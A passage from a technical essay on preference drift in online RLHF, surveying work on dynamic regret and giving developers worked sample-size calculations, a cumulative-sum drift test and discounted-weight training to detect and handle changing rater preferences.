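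Optimistic methods, such as Bai and colleagues' count-based exploration and VPO in Chen and colleagues' monograph, are natural candidates for meeting the second condition. Wei and Luo say that, as far as they know, all bandit algorithms based on upper confidence bounds satisfy their requirements. Nobody appears to have proved the third condition for an online RLHF learner.

### The missing dynamic regret theorem

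Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have some of the parts that a theorem for online RLHF would need.

| Work | What can change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Bradley-Terry reward | Choosing new comparisons |
| *SkillShift-Bench* | A web agent's environment, with a KL penalty | Learning from pairwise verdicts |
| *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | General preference function | A benchmark that changes |
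| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Preferences in a finite set of states | A benchmark that changes |
| Liu and colleagues | Payoffs of a two-player game | Learning from pairwise verdicts |
| Lee and Oh | Weights of a logistic reward | Pairs of responses and a KL penalty |
| Shi and colleagues | Raters' departures from an ideal oracle | An ideal oracle that changes |

*SkillShift-Bench* comes closest in its definition of regret, since it compares each episode with the best KL-regularised policy for that episode. Work on iterative DPO still assumes a fixed oracle. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* extends its finite bound on top-ranked regret to online DPO, but also for a single preference function.

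Lee and Oh's bound on estimation error already solves part of the problem. Under Bradley-Terry, a verdict depends on the difference between two responses' features through a logistic model, so the bound should apply to comparisons, with the feature difference replacing a single option's features.

A proof still has to show that the learner's own policies keep collecting the comparisons it needs. Extending Xiong and colleagues' proof to drifting preferences would require a confidence set, built from discounted data, that always contains the current best policy, while the KL limit restricts which responses the learner can test. The proof would then have to convert the remaining uncertainty into a bound on dynamic regret. A bound of order V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) looks achievable for linear rewards. Proving a rate that benefits from the KL penalty would be harder, because squared errors would also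 have to stay small as preferences drift.

Nash learning needs the same step for a whole table of preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest using online mirror descent to reduce the computation their fixed-preference algorithms need. Lee and Oh apply discounting to that technique, so combining the two papers' methods would be a sensible place to start.

### What developers can do now

Developers don't need a theorem to measure drift. They should record the time, rater and guideline version for every verdict, and repeat a fixed set of pairs in every batch. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related case for collecting moral judgments from the same people over time, because a single session can't show whether their preferences are stable.

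Suppose raters chose the first response of a pair 70% of the time in an early batch, and the true probability has fallen to 65% by a later batch. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs about 1,400 comparisons from each batch, or about 5% of a weekly batch of 26,000. If many earlier batches have established the 70% figure precisely, about 680 new comparisons are enough.

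| Fall in win probability | Verdicts in each of two batches | New verdicts if 0.70 is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 360 | 170 |
| 0.70 to 0.65 | 1,400 | 680 |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 8,400 | 4,200 |
| 0.70 to 0.69 | 33,000 | 17,000 |

These numbers apply to independent verdicts. If 20 raters give 70 verdicts each, their individual habits make the average less reliable, so the test needs more verdicts or more raters. Asking the same raters both times removes some of this noise, but they may remember a pair and repeat their old answer. Comparing returning raters with new ones helps separate changes of mind from changes in who is rating.

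The verdicts can cover many pairs, and shifts in different pairs can cancel out in the average. A chi-squared test that checks each pair separately needs about 3,200 verdicts per batch to detect such shifts of five points across 14 pairs, and about 8,000 across 140.

Weekly testing over 36 weeks involves 35 tests, which at the 5% level produce almost two false alarms on average even if nothing changes. A cumulative-sum test reduces false alarms by keeping a running score. To watch for a fall from 0.70 to 0.65, the developer subtracts 0.074 each time the first response wins and adds 0.154 each time it loses, resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the alarm is set to go off when the score reaches 11.5, false alarms occur less than once per 98,000 verdicts on average. The test detects the fall after about 2,000 verdicts, which takes about ten days at 1,400 repeated verdicts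 a week. The developer can use a second score, with suitable steps, to watch for a rise.

If an alarm follows a change in guidelines, developers can drop the affected older comparisons. For gradual drift, they can use NS-DPO's weights, which need only a small change to the training loss. With 36 weekly batches, ten features and V = 1, the theorem's formula gives γ ≈ 0.95 per week, so a comparison loses half its weight in about 13 weeks.

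V is hard to know, so developers can choose γ from the data. They can train a model with each of several values of γ on all but the latest batch, then keep the value whose model best predicts that batch's verdicts. If γ = 1 gives the best predictions, the old comparisons are still worth their full weight.
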